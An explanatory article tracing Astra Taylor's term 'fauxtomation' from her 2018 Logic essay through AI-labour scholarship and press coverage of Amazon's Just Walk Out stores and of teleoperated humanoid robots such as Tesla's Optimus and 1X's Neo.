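# "Fauxtomation": how Astra Taylor's word for fake automation spread through AI scholarship and the press

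## Taylor's 2018 essay and its adoption by scholars

"Fauxtomation" is a word for technology that looks automatic although people still do the work, often for low pay or none. It combines *faux*, French for "false", with "automation". The writer Astra Taylor proposed it in a 2018 magazine essay, and scholars who study the labour behind artificial intelligence (AI) began using it within a few years. It has since appeared in press coverage of Amazon's checkout-free stores and in the debate about remotely controlled robots.

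Taylor is a writer, documentary filmmaker and organiser who co-founded the Debt Collective, a union for people in debt, according to the introduction to the Cleveland Review of Books' *Facts that Care about your Feelings*. In her first book, *The People's Platform* (2014), she attacked the belief that the internet would spread power and income more evenly. Her essay "The Automation Charade" appeared in August 2018 in the fifth issue of *Logic*, a San Francisco technology magazine. The issue's theme was failure, and its contents page (*Failure*, 2018) lists the essay with the line "Finding the human in the machine". Haymarket Books later reprinted the essay in Taylor's collection *Remake the World* (2021).

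The word is at least a year older than the essay. On 24 June 2017 a blogger published a post titled *Fauxtomation* (2017) and credited the word to Taylor's Twitter account, where it had appeared five days earlier. By the blogger's account, Mel Healy took only a day to write an essay linking it to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man inside. The blogger's own target was Eatsa, a restaurant where customers ordered on a screen and collected their meals from a lit compartment while about five employees prepared the food behind the façade. So people who met the word in its first week already credited Taylor with it. Someone else may still have coined it before her, since the pun is easy to make.

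### The argument of "The Automation Charade"

*The Automation Charade* (2018) begins with a manager telling an exhausted employee that someone else would do the job for less, or that some *thing* would do it for free. Taylor's first concern is this threat. She writes that automation is "both a reality and an ideology", and employers can use the ideology against workers whether or not such a machine exists. She calls the ideology's central belief the "myth of human obsolescence".

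Her main case is the Fight for 15, the campaign in which American fast-food workers went on strike in 2013 for a wage of $15 an hour. The Employment Policies Institute, a conservative think tank, responded with a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal*, where it argued that the strikers' real opponent was technology, because a $15 wage would force restaurants to automate. A few years later Ed Rensi, a former chief executive of McDonald's, made the same prediction. He soon announced on Forbes.com that it had come true, because McDonald's was installing touchscreen ordering kiosks across the country.

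Taylor watched McDonald's video showing off the kiosks and was struck by how little automation was in it. Customers entered their own orders, doing work that cashiers had been paid to do, and young employees carried meals to the tables. Taylor thought the scene was closer to the automat, a mid-century restaurant where diners served themselves from small compartments, than to science fiction. She offered "fauxtomation" as a better name.

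Taylor's evidence here is one promotional video, and she does not count cashiers before and after the kiosks arrived. A cashier can still lose shifts to a kiosk, whether or not the customer's tapping counts as work. She more or less grants this when she writes that jobs may disappear and pay may fall while people go on working beside the machines. The example supports a narrower but still useful point, that an employer can stop paying for a task without a machine taking it over. This is relocated labour, work that seems to have disappeared but has moved to someone else.

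Taylor uses socialist feminism to argue that even tapping a screen for thirty seconds is work. Socialist feminists have long argued that capitalism depends on work that is neither paid nor even recognised as work, especially housework. Taylor draws on Ruth Cowan's *More Work for Mother*, a history of household technology. In Cowan's account, electric irons and vacuum cleaners added to women's daily chores because standards of cleanliness rose as the machines spread. Housekeeping also became more solitary and more exclusively women's work.

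Taylor also draws on Silvia Federici, the feminist theorist associated with the 1970s campaign for wages for housework. In a passage of the essay that a reader quoted on the art site e-flux, Federici is asked about a future in which masses of people have no productive work left to do. She rejects the premise, saying, "Don't let them make you think that you are disposable." Taylor took her to mean that the paid economy would collapse without unpaid care and housework. Much of the kiosk argument depends on this point, because someone who counts only paid work can think McDonald's is saving labour, while someone who follows Federici sees the company getting that labour without paying for it.

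The other large group of workers in *The Automation Charade* are paid content moderators, whom users do not see. They look at beheadings, rape and animal torture so that social media users do not have to. Taylor's source is *The Moderators*, a 2017 documentary by Adrian Chen and Ciarán Cassidy. She puts the number of moderators in the hundreds of thousands, and cites Chen for the claim that they outnumber the official employees of Facebook or Google. Many live in the Philippines or India, where wages are comparatively low. Taylor calls them "fauxtomatons". She argues that users credit an algorithm with cleaning their feeds because few people are curious about how the services they use every day work.

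### Three meanings and a concession

Taylor used one word for at least three different things, which are easy to confuse. At the McDonald's kiosk, work has moved to the customer, who knows they are doing it, so nobody is hidden. In content moderation, hidden staff do work that people wrongly attribute to software. The third is overselling, as with the Tovala "smart oven", which connects to Wi-Fi and scans barcodes for instructions on reheating ready-made meals that arrive by subscription. Taylor calls this the "more harmless form" of fauxtomation, a marketing ploy. Her complaint is that the oven is an expensive toaster with a silly slogan, which has nothing to do with anyone's labour.

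Each case requires different evidence. For the kiosk, we need to know how many minutes of work shifted to customers and how many paid hours disappeared. For the social network, we need to know what share of decisions a person makes and what the company has told the public about it. For the oven, it is enough to compare the advertisement with the appliance. Exaggerated advertising does not prove that a company has a hidden workforce, and many companies with hidden workforces also run software that does a great deal.

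Later users of the word have tended to keep the idea of hidden workers and drop the rest of Taylor's meaning. Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks* gives, as Taylor's own definition, a process that makes human labour invisible so that machines seem smarter than they are. Taylor's kiosk example would not meet that definition, but it does fit the novel the piece discusses, Joanne McNeil's *Wrong Way*, about a driverless car with a driver hidden in a secret compartment. (McNeil and Taylor had earlier written an essay together, "The Dads of Tech".) Ricky Gonzalez, in a University of Chicago thesis, also applies the word to self-service kiosks in fast-food restaurants. Where Taylor focused on the work customers do at the touchscreen, Gonzalez finds the concealed labour in the production of the food, which the screen keeps out of the customer's mind.

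Taylor did not claim that all automation is fake. Early on she writes that remarkable changes are under way, and near the end she lists some that have already happened: digital photography and Instagram ruined Kodak, Netflix and Amazon drove the video-rental chain Blockbuster out of business, and cash machines made "countless bank tellers obsolete". She adds that machine learning and machine vision put a new range of jobs at risk. Some of those who quote her leave out these concessions, which may or may not answer the critics who think her word belittles real automation.

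Taylor objects to the grammar of "robots are taking our jobs", which makes the robot the one who acts. She would rather say that capitalists are investing in robots to weaken and replace workers and get richer, though she admits this is less catchy. She therefore demands a federal job guarantee or a shorter working week, collective ownership of the robots, and a basic income under the slogan "Wages for All Work". These demands would make sense even if the robots were real. When fauxtomation is presented as automation, she wants people to "call it out as such".

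Taylor seems to have made little use of the word afterwards, apart from the 2021 reprint. In December 2023 she told the podcast Tech Won't Save Us that she used to write much more explicitly about technology and now prefers to treat it as one part of work, health care, education and the rest of life. The host mentioned her *Logic* piece, but "fauxtomation" did not come up. Her key phrase by then was "manufactured insecurity", meaning the insecurity that an economy creates so that people will accept bad terms. The idea resembles the opening of the 2018 essay, in which a manager uses the threat of automation to make a worker insecure.

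### Crawford's *Atlas of AI*

Kate Crawford makes the most developed scholarly use of the word. Her book *Atlas of AI* (2021) is about what AI is physically made of, from lithium mines to warehouses, and its chapter on labour discusses fauxtomation alongside "Potemkin AI". That term, which alludes to the sham villages of Russian legend, means a system that shows investors and journalists what an automated service would look like while people do the work behind it.

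Crawford's best example is x.ai, a start-up unrelated to Elon Musk's later company xAI. It sold a digital assistant called Amy and advertised that Amy could "magically schedule meetings". The Bloomberg journalist Ellen Huet found that contract workers were checking and rewriting Amy's messages, sometimes in fourteen-hour shifts, and could not go home until the email queue was empty. One told Huet of leaving work "totally numb". Facebook's assistant, M, also depended on paid workers who reviewed and edited every message. Crawford writes that such products can be read charitably, as early versions that demonstrate an idea, or uncharitably, as vendors' attempts to gain market share by deceiving people.

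Crawford then turns to Taylor, crediting her with the examples of the fast-food kiosk and the supermarket self-checkout. She adds that fauxtomation "does not directly replace human labor" but "relocates and disperses it in space and time". Taylor had said something close to this about one restaurant. Crawford applies it to a whole industry, in which crowdworkers are spread across several continents, consumers correct errors without pay, and companies tell investors that intelligent machines are responsible for the work. She calls reliance on such hidden work "a core logic of how AI works", at least until someone finds another way to build AI at large scale.

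She also argues that scattering work makes workers easier to exploit, because they lose sight of its result and of one another. She has decent evidence for the low pay. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, surveyed 3,500 crowdworkers in seventy-five countries and found that a substantial number earned less than their local minimum wage, although most were highly educated.

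The survey shows that the work exists and pays badly, but not how much of it there is compared with the work the machines took over. The word "relocates" can suggest that the two amounts are equal, but Crawford gives no such count. She does say that companies cut costs this way, possibly because the relocated labour is cheaper, because there is less of it, or both.

The phrase "in space and time" also covers two arrangements that a customer might want to tell apart. The people behind Amy were doing the assistant's job while the client waited for an answer. Data labellers, who mark up images or text so that a model can learn from them, have usually finished before the model goes into service, and the model may then sort a million pictures unsupervised. Working Library's *Fauxtomation*, a reading note on Taylor's idea, uses labelling as its main example, describing software that recognises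 dogs and cars in photographs and the thousands of badly paid people whose tedious work made it possible. The injustice may be just as great, but the software does recognise the dogs. If past human labour is enough to make a system fauxtomation, then nearly every system that learns from human examples qualifies, and "faux" no longer means much.

Crawford includes some cases where the people are in plain sight, such as the safety driver at the wheel of a self-driving car. She also includes website visitors who have to pick out street numbers or cars in a grid of pictures to prove they are human, and who train Google's image recognition for free as they do it.

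### The chess machine and Amazon's platform

Nearly everyone cites the Mechanical Turk as the ancestor of fauxtomation. In 1770 the Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen built a cabinet of wood and clockwork with a life-size figure in a turban, which played chess against human opponents and beat them. He showed it at the court of Empress Maria Theresa of Austria. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* describes the trick. Von Kempelen would open the machine and let observers inspect the clockwork, which was only for show, while a human player sat in a chamber under the chessboard and worked the figure by candlelight. Crawford writes that the dignitaries who saw it were all utterly convinced, but according to the Scientific American article, many people at the time began to suspect a hidden operator.

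Amazon gave the same name to an online marketplace for small tasks, launched in 2005. Crawford traces it to a failure of Amazon's own software, which could not reliably find duplicate product pages on the company's site. After several expensive attempts, the engineers gave the job to people. The marketplace now lets other businesses do the same, and Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, called it "artificial artificial intelligence". A business that posts a task there knows that people will do it, since the name is a joke about that, but those who use the finished product can be fooled.

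### Ghost work, Potemkin AI and heteromation

Three other terms overlap with fauxtomation. Ghost work, from Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's 2019 book, means the unseen paid tasks that keep online and AI services running, whatever the company says about its product. Potemkin AI means a system, such as x.ai's Amy, that its makers present as artificial intelligence although it is mainly a façade for human workers, so the term excludes both the restaurant kiosk and the oven. Heteromation, a term from the informatics scholars Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, means computer-mediated work that earns money for companies and little or nothing for the people who do it, whether or not anyone pretends a machine does it.

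*Ghost Work* opens with people such as Joan, who lives in Houston with her 81-year-old mother and began doing tasks on Amazon's marketplace a year after moving in to care for her. Some of her best-paid work is labelling pictures that social media users have flagged as offensive. From Houston, she does much the same work as the moderators Taylor describes in the Philippines and India. The Social Science Research Council, in its own explanation of the term, says that generating and labelling training data typically pays under two dollars an hour and that most of the workers are in Asia, Latin America and Africa.

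The term "heteromation" predates Taylor's. The people who coined it explained it on the anthropology blog CASTAC (2017) in May 2017, a month before her tweet, with examples that start with checking out your own groceries and go on to citizen science, computer games, online reviews and Amazon's task marketplace. *Heteromation and its (dis)contents* describes in its abstract how one kind of technology drives people out of the work and another draws them back in on different terms. That is arguably a more careful account of the kiosk than Taylor's, because it recognizes that machines do replace people before other people are drawn back into the work. But "heteromation" is a much uglier word, and I suspect few readers outside the field have ever used it in conversation.

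### Later scholarship

Scholars after Crawford used Taylor's word for different purposes. In *Performing Automation*, Kelly Pendergrast (2022) uses it for exaggerated claims of automation that obscure or devalue what people do. Her main subject is robots as performers, which people operate like puppets. These operators are now often far away, like those who fly drones or assist "self-driving" cars. She argues that distance cuts these workers off from the audience they perform for.

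The chapter on labour in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) takes the word further from its origin. It finds "fauxtomation" a more accurate name for the hidden chains of labour behind digital automation, but considers ghost work alone too narrow to describe them, so it adds four more burdens. The first is technical debt, the upkeep that hasty software leaves to whoever maintains it later. The second is intellectual debt, which builds up when people rely on working systems without understanding why they work. The third is the labour of users and communities who take part in a system, and the fourth is the labour of critics who find its faults. Critics who expose a bad system, presumably including those who call it fauxtomation, help to make the next version acceptable.

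Scholars have adopted the word unevenly, and some cite the essay without using it. Sue Curry Jansen and Jeff Pooley reviewed *Atlas of AI* at length, and their *Neither Artificial nor Intelligent* repeats the terms "Potemkin AI" and "artificial artificial intelligence" but not "fauxtomation". Antonio Casilli's handbook chapter *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists Taylor's essay among its references, along with Cowan's history of housework.

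*Pseudo-Automation* (2024) studies self-checkout in shops, a subject similar to Taylor's kiosk example, and uses a near-synonym for her term. It draws attention to the employees who stay, whom Taylor mentioned only briefly. Borrowing the idea of "patchwork" from Fox and colleagues' research on cleaning and waste work, it describes staff whose tasks shrink when the machine works and whose role changes when it breaks down. On this view, the cashier's labour goes partly to the customer and partly to a colleague who now looks after the machines.

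The word was still in use in 2025 and 2026. An artistic-research page from about October 2025 is titled *FAUXTOMATION*. In February 2026, *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, a paper on delivery robots, cited Taylor for the point that invisible human effort supports supposedly autonomous processes.

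## Amazon's Just Walk Out stores and the word's arrival in the press, 2024

Until 2024, mostly scholars and essayists used the word "fauxtomation". That spring, Amazon announced that its American grocery stores would stop using Just Walk Out, a system that lets shoppers leave without stopping at a till. Websites picked up a year-old report about workers in India who had helped run the system, and the popular press began using Taylor's word.

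Amazon introduced the system in 2016 at Amazon Go, a small convenience store in Seattle that opened to the public in January 2018. In 2020 it extended the system to its Amazon Fresh supermarkets.

### From entry to receipt

A shopper enters by tapping a credit card, scanning a palm or using a code in an app. In a 2023 explainer, Amazon says the system then assigns the shopper a numeric code, which is linked to the payment method and lasts until they leave. Ceiling cameras track where each person is and where their hands are relative to the shelves. When a hand touches a product, machine-learning software identifies what the shopper took and adds it to a virtual cart, or removes it if the shopper puts it back. Weight sensors in the shelves help with items too small for the cameras to see well, such as chewing gum and lipstick. When the shopper walks out, the system charges the card and sends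 a receipt.

It is hard to tell whether a shopper at the shelf is taking an item, returning it or just rummaging. Travellers' bags block the cameras in airport shops, and at a stadium half the customers may be wearing the same jersey. The software used to analyse the shopper's movements first, then the item, then the quantity. Later in 2024 Amazon described a new model that analyses data from all the cameras and sensors at once, and promised that it would produce receipts faster.

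In an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*, Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice president who helped invent the software, described several jobs people do to support it. Some label data by watching video of shopping trips and marking who took what. Workers also check a sample of trips for accuracy, because the system "can't audit itself". When the model's confidence in an answer falls below a set threshold, a person may look at the video before the customer gets a receipt and so, unlike a labeller, help determine what the customer is charged.

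Amazon's 2023 explainer leaves out all of these workers. In it, an Amazon scientist says the technology "feels like magic" to anyone who does not know how it works. The explainer does mention a store attendant, whom the system alerts when a misplaced item needs to be reshelved.

### How a 2023 report went viral in 2024

Theo Wayt of The Information, a technology news site, had reported in May 2023 that Just Walk Out was in trouble. His story was largely about business. Amazon had offered the system to Woolworths, Australia's largest retailer, and the department store chain Kohl's had considered it, but few big chains had signed up and the team was struggling to control its costs. The project took 2,000 technologists and hundreds of millions of dollars in cloud computing, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's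 board.

Wayt also reported that in mid-2022 over a thousand people in India were working on the system for Amazon. They labelled video and double-checked some transactions. Retail Insight Network quotes him as putting the rate in mid-May 2022 at "about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales". Amazon's internal target was between 20 and 50. The figure of 700, which hardly anyone noticed at the time, came from an anonymous source who had worked on the technology, according to Scientific American.

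On 2 April 2024 The Information published Wayt's interview with Tony Hoggett, who ran Amazon's grocery stores. Hoggett said that the Fresh stores would replace Just Walk Out with Dash Carts, trolleys on which customers scan their shopping as they go. The decision covered 28 Fresh stores and two branches of Whole Foods, which Amazon owns.

Zeff's article for the technology site Gizmodo, *Amazon Ditches ‘Just Walk Out’ Checkouts at Its Grocery Stores*, then combined the new story with the old figures. It said the cashiers "were simply moved off-site, and they watched you as you shopped". Boing Boing (2024) reprinted the passage on 3 April under a headline saying that the AI checkout had turned out to be 1,000 workers watching people shop. OSnews also reprinted it, under a headline that described the system as consisting of those 1,000 people, as if it used no cameras or software.

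The number also changed as the story was retold. Gizmodo's *Amazon Fresh ‘Just Walk Out’* says roughly 70% of customers needed review in 2022. But Wayt told the Seattle radio station KUOW, in *Is Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' technology powered by AI*, that a review could be of someone picking up an item and putting it back. One shopper could presumably generate several reviews and the next none, so 700 reviews may have come from far fewer than 700 sales. Pixel Envy's *Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Technology Is an Illusion* went further, reasoning that if the reporting was right, only 30% of transactions were automated, and asking how this was not "basically a scam". But even a reviewed sale might have needed a person for only one item, while the software handled the rest.

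Writing in The Information that week, Wayt called his story's sudden fame a telling example of how online media spread and distort information. He thought readers had ignored the workers in 2023 because chatbots were new and still amazed people, and that by 2024 online pundits wanted to attack what they had earlier promoted.

The viral version of the story is still repeated. In teaching material for business students that cites Gizmodo, Nickels, McHugh and McHugh (2024) describe "offshore cashiers" who "frantically reviewed and rewatched store videos". The research paper *Pseudo-Automation* is more careful and includes Amazon's denial, but it also says that people had to review roughly 70% of transactions, and it dates the report to 2024.

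### What Amazon denied

Amazon first called the claims "misleading and inaccurate". On 17 April it published a longer reply by Kumar, including a section on whether people in India were running the system manually. Amazon (2024) said that its workers label and annotate shopping data but "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts", and that the software generates the receipts by itself. It added that human reviewers are common in any AI system that has to be accurate.

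Kumar conceded rather more in his interview with Del Rey, published the same day. He said Amazon had labelled "a significant portion" of the early transactions when it was setting up its large stores. When Del Rey asked about 700 in every 1,000, Kumar said the number "sounds high" but that he did not know. He insisted that this labelling did not happen while the system was producing a receipt. He said people did check a small share of receipts, but he would not say how small.

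Both sides accept that people in India labelled footage and validated some transactions, as Amazon had acknowledged to Wayt in 2023. They disagree about how many people did this work and what the 700 reviews were for. Amazon told *Scientific American* that "far fewer" workers annotate shopping data than the press had reported, but that it "can't disclose numbers". Wayt describes the reviews as a burden the company was trying to reduce, while Kumar describes them mostly as training data for the model. The internal target seems to support Wayt's account, since a company that only wanted training data would have less reason to cap the number of reviews per sale. But this isn't conclusive, because labelling also costs money.

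The claim that workers watched shoppers live has the least evidence. Wayt's own summary of his report describes people labelling and double-checking, and customers often got their receipts hours after leaving, which KUOW attributes to reviewers going back over the footage. Somebody following a shopper live could have finished the bill by the time the shopper reached the door. Wooden (2024), in *Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*, also thought it more likely that people had reviewed the video afterwards. The late receipts are also awkward for Amazon, because they suggest that human review delayed many bills, unless the software itself was slow. Amazon said in its April reply that it was working on faster and more reliable receipts.

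### What 700 reviews say about cashiers

Amazon has not published the number of reviewers or the share of receipts they check, for 2022 or any later year. Nor has anyone reported how long a review took, so the famous figure is little help in estimating how much work the system saved.

If a cashier needed three minutes to serve a customer, 1,000 sales would take 50 hours of cashiers' time. This timing and the review times below are invented for illustration. With 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, whether reviewers would spend less time than cashiers depends on how long each review takes.

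| Invented time per review | Reviewers' time for 1,000 sales | Compared with 50 cashier hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5 hours 50 minutes | 88% less |
| 2 minutes | 23 hours 20 minutes | 53% less |
| 5 minutes | 58 hours 20 minutes | 17% more |

A reviewer who only has to decide whether a hand took one yoghurt or two might need less than half a minute, and the system would then have removed most of the checkout work. It might have removed none if the reviewer has to follow a family around a supermarket on several cameras. On these assumptions, reviewing would take as much time as ordinary checkout if each review lasted a little over four minutes. Gizmodo's line about cashiers moving off-site would be fair only if reviews took about that long. At 50 reviews per 1,000 sales, the upper end of Amazon's target, even five-minute reviews would total just over four hours.

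The table counts hours, not the wages Amazon pays for them. If a reviewer in India earns much less than a cashier in Seattle, the company could save money even in the last row, where the amount of work has gone up. That would be relocated labour. The table also leaves out the labelling that went into building the model, a cost Amazon could spread over every store it opened afterwards.

The other well-known figure, the 1,000 workers, is no easier to interpret. In 2023 Amazon said the system was in more than 70 of its own stores and more than 85 belonging to other companies, which would make six or seven workers per store. That sounds like a lot for a stadium snack stand but not many for a supermarket open all day. The worker and store counts also come from different years, and an unknown number of the workers were labelling video to train the model rather than checking customers' bills.

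### The system after the grocery stores

Amazon announced the removal of Just Walk Out before the story went viral, so that publicity does not explain the decision. Kumar told Del Rey that people doing a big weekly shop want to see a running total and know whether their coupons have worked, but with Just Walk Out they can't see either until the receipt arrives. He also said that carts will always cost less, because a store needs carts in proportion to its shoppers, whereas Just Walk Out has to cover the whole floor. Amazon was also about to rearrange its Fresh stores, and a spokesman said the new layouts would have meant retraining the system significantly. Retail Insight Network blames the labelling, which it says had become too labour-intensive for the improvement it brought. Wayt's figures are consistent with that, but they do not show how much the cost of reviewers influenced the decision.

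The Dash Cart is closer to Taylor's kiosk than the Just Walk Out system it replaced. Customers scan and weigh their own groceries, although the cart also uses cameras to recognise what they put in it. The Stranger (2024), a Seattle newspaper, called the cart essentially a modified self-checkout kiosk. Few others noted that Amazon was replacing paid reviewers overseas with unpaid shoppers.

In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its Fresh shops and checkout-free Go stores because it had not found "the right economic model" for expanding them. Only 14 Go stores were left by then, according to Fortune (2026). VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon’s store closures may signal for unattended retail* reports that most of the shops closed by 1 February, while those in California stayed open longer to meet state rules.

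The technology has spread. About 140 shops run by other companies used Just Walk Out in April 2024, and more than 360, in five countries, used it by early 2026. Amazon also uses it in the break rooms of more than 40 of its North American warehouses. A college in Washington state is among the latest customers, according to VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026). AWS's product page, *Amazon Just Walk Out*, now also offers lanes that read radio tags on clothing and souvenirs, so cameras don't have to recognise the goods. The page advertises "autonomous retail" and, like the explainer of 2023, does not mention human reviewers. Amazon says the reviewers' share of the work has fallen a long way since 2022. That may well be true, but the company has released nothing that would let an outsider check.

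### "Fauxtomation" in *Scientific American*

Shortly after Kumar's reply, the journalist Brian Contreras wrote a short history for Scientific American of people passed off as machines, opening with the removal of Just Walk Out. The article's subtitle uses "fauxtomation" for human labour hidden behind what looks like a robot or AI tool. Contreras asked Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, to define the word, and she said that fauxtomation "hides the human work and also falsely inflates the value of the 'automated' solution".

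Taylor's name does not appear in the text of the Scientific American article, which presents the word as a nickname already in use. Raicu's own centre does credit Taylor in its notice about the article.

Raicu's definition combines two of the things Taylor meant in 2018, hidden workers and overselling, but does not cover the McDonald's kiosk. Raicu attributes the practice to the rush to sell products before they work as advertised, and says that some firms see the hidden workers as "an interim step" until the automation improves. On that account, fauxtomation is a flaw in an unfinished product that better software would fix. Taylor, by contrast, was writing about employers who use the threat of machines to keep wages down, which better software would make more convincing.

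Contreras's most recent example shows how far the meaning had moved. Early in 2024 a comedy special appeared online, presented as an imitation of the late comedian George Carlin by a machine-learning program trained on his work. Under threat of a lawsuit from Carlin's estate, one of its creators admitted through a spokesperson that a person had written the jokes. A human was passing for a machine, so the case easily fits Raicu's definition, but it has almost nothing to do with Taylor's politics. It involves no distant contractor and no cashier who lost shifts, and the people who hid the human work stood to gain from it. At the end of the article, Contreras worries about "unwary consumers". He mentions the workers in India and the moderators who sort through pornography, but he does not discuss what anyone earns.

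The word did not catch on widely in coverage of the stores. The Living Library, an online digest, brought it to more readers by reposting the passage from *Scientific American*, but did not put it to new use. Gizmodo, which had done the most to spread the story, followed it with *10 Modern ‘Mechanical Turks’*, a list of similar cases named after the old chess machine. Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024) focused on the technology, concluding that AI was not yet ready to operate alone in crowded places such as shops and roads.

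Taylor's argument about labour appeared in the coverage, mostly in pieces that did not use her word. The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky told KUOW that hiding workers helps to devalue their labour, because a company can more easily pay the lowest possible wage to workers nobody knows about. It also impresses investors, who think they are buying powerful software with low running costs. The Stranger described the stores as arbitrage, in which a company profits from the difference in wages between two countries. A commentary in Tech Policy Press said that much of what passes for AI is just outsourcing, and offered another term, "pre-automation", for companies that employ people to do work they have promised a machine will do. Its author, who developed the idea with colleagues at Princeton, says that such companies extract unpaid labour and investors' money while they work towards a monopoly.

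## Remotely controlled robots, 2024 to 2026

Some robot makers also rely on people to do work they have promised a machine will do. Amazon's workers in India looked at video of shopping trips, whereas a robot's operator moves its arms while the customer watches. Engineers call this teleoperation. Since 2024 it has caused arguments about Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, and 1X's household humanoid, Neo. Commentators on both seem not to have used Taylor's word. The researchers who did apply it to robots studied small delivery robots by following them around Seoul.

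### How an operator moves a robot

The operator usually wears a virtual-reality (VR) headset that shows the robot's camera feed, and holds a controller in each hand. Software tracks the controllers many times a second, calculates the joint angles that would put the robot's hands in the matching position, and sends those angles to the robot's motors. Some companies instead use a motion-capture suit, which tracks more of the operator's body. 1X's operators wear Quest 3 headsets, a consumer model, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

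A remote operator rarely controls everything a robot does. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a blog post drawing on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, distinguishes three kinds of control, which the same robot can combine. A pre-programmed robot repeats fixed instructions, as many dancing robots do, an autonomous robot decides its movements as it goes, and a teleoperated robot copies a person. A humanoid has to correct its balance constantly, and a distant operator cannot feel it tipping, so its own software keeps it upright even when a person is moving its arms.

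Companies use operators to make demonstrations go well, to complete tasks that the robot cannot do, and to collect recordings. During a session, a computer stores the camera images and the operator's movements at each moment. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the movements from the images, and if the training works, the network can take over from the operator. But a small mistake can put the robot in a position that no operator recorded, where the network's next prediction is likely to be worse, so engineers need a great many recordings of the same task.

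Producing training data for humanoid robots is tedious. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Tesla still needs more of this data. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in October 2026 that the company needed 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots practising in an "Optimus Academy", according to Stanciuc's *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (2026).

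### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla held its "We, Robot" event on 10 October 2024 at a Warner Bros. film lot near Los Angeles, mainly to present a driverless taxi. About half a dozen Optimus robots walked through the crowd, poured drinks, played rock-paper-scissors and chatted. According to Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s Optimus bot stole the show at Tesla’s robo-taxi unveil*, Musk told the guests that the robots would "walk among you" and did not mention any operators. When one guest asked, an operator replied through the robot, "Today I'm assisted by a human. I'm not yet fully autonomous."

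Others worked it out for themselves. Hubicki and other roboticists recognised teleoperation at once from the way the robots moved their upper bodies, and each robot also had a different voice. Heise's *We, Robots* pointed to the lack of delay before the robots spoke, and to one that stumbled over the word "autonomous". Hetzner concluded that the machines had shown no true artificial intelligence, which goes too far if Hubicki is right that they were balancing and walking by themselves.

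The investor Josh Wolfe thought the remote control worth celebrating but called it "totally dishonest" to present the robots as autonomous. Omar Qazi, a Tesla influencer, admitted that people were moving the robots like puppets, and challenged anyone unimpressed to build one that could cross a crowded party without hurting anybody. Hubicki complained that the event was supposed to show where Tesla stood against its competitors in autonomous control, and that a viewer who did not know about the operators would have placed the company years ahead of its real position. The Los Angeles Times reported that Tesla may have used operators because Musk made a late request for the robots to attend, though this hardly explains why he did not mention the operators.

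The second incident is less clear. In early December 2025 an Optimus was handing out water bottles at a Tesla event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized". It knocked some bottles off the table, raised both hands to its head and fell over backwards. Electrek's *Tesla Optimus robot takes a suspicious tumble in new demo* interpreted the gesture as an operator pulling off a headset, and called it a "Wizard of Oz" moment. Vice drew the same conclusion. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, describes the cause as unknown and the headset theory as online speculation. Tesla did not immediately answer his request for comment.

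The gesture is decent evidence of a remote operator, since the robot had nothing on its head to remove and Tesla had used operators at earlier events. It is not proof, because a network trained on recordings of people in headsets might conceivably copy the movement of taking one off. Two months earlier, Musk had said that a video of Optimus doing kung fu showed "AI, not tele-operated". That may also be true, because a robot that can perform a practised routine alone may still need help handing a bottle to a stranger.

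None of these reports calls Optimus "fauxtomation". The nearest term is "fauxtonomy", which the consultant Marc Palatucci uses for products that people think run without human control but that depend on it at least partly. In *The Autonomy Illusion*, Palatucci (2025) applies it to Optimus, robotaxis and Tesla's driving software. He is concerned with whether the public and investors have been misled, and does not discuss what the "human puppet masters" earn. Scientific American had already extended Taylor's word to teleoperated robots six months before the party in Burbank. Its examples included a food delivery robot that "might actually be a young video game enthusiast piloting it from afar".

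### 1X's Neo

In late October 2025, 1X opened pre-orders for Neo, a humanoid robot it advertised for chores such as laundry and dishes. It charged $20,000 or $499 a month. Neo is about 168 centimetres tall, has a soft body and runs for four hours on a charge, according to Merritt (2026). When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried the robot, every task required a remote operator, DroneXL (2025) reported. Even with an operator, Neo took two minutes to fold a shirt, struggled with a fridge door and nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher, Gizmodo noted. Because a person was controlling the robot, better artificial intelligence alone would not have fixed all of these problems.

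1X was more open than Tesla. It tells customers on its website that a "1X Expert" can steer the robot through chores it does not know. A *Computerworld* article, quoted by the Open Legal Blog Archive (2025), called the launch video "smoke and mirrors", made almost entirely by teleoperation, but acknowledged that the company did not claim otherwise. Not everyone who sees the video will see the website, though. 1X's post of the video on X had over 69 million impressions by late October 2026, and its text did not label the video as teleoperated.

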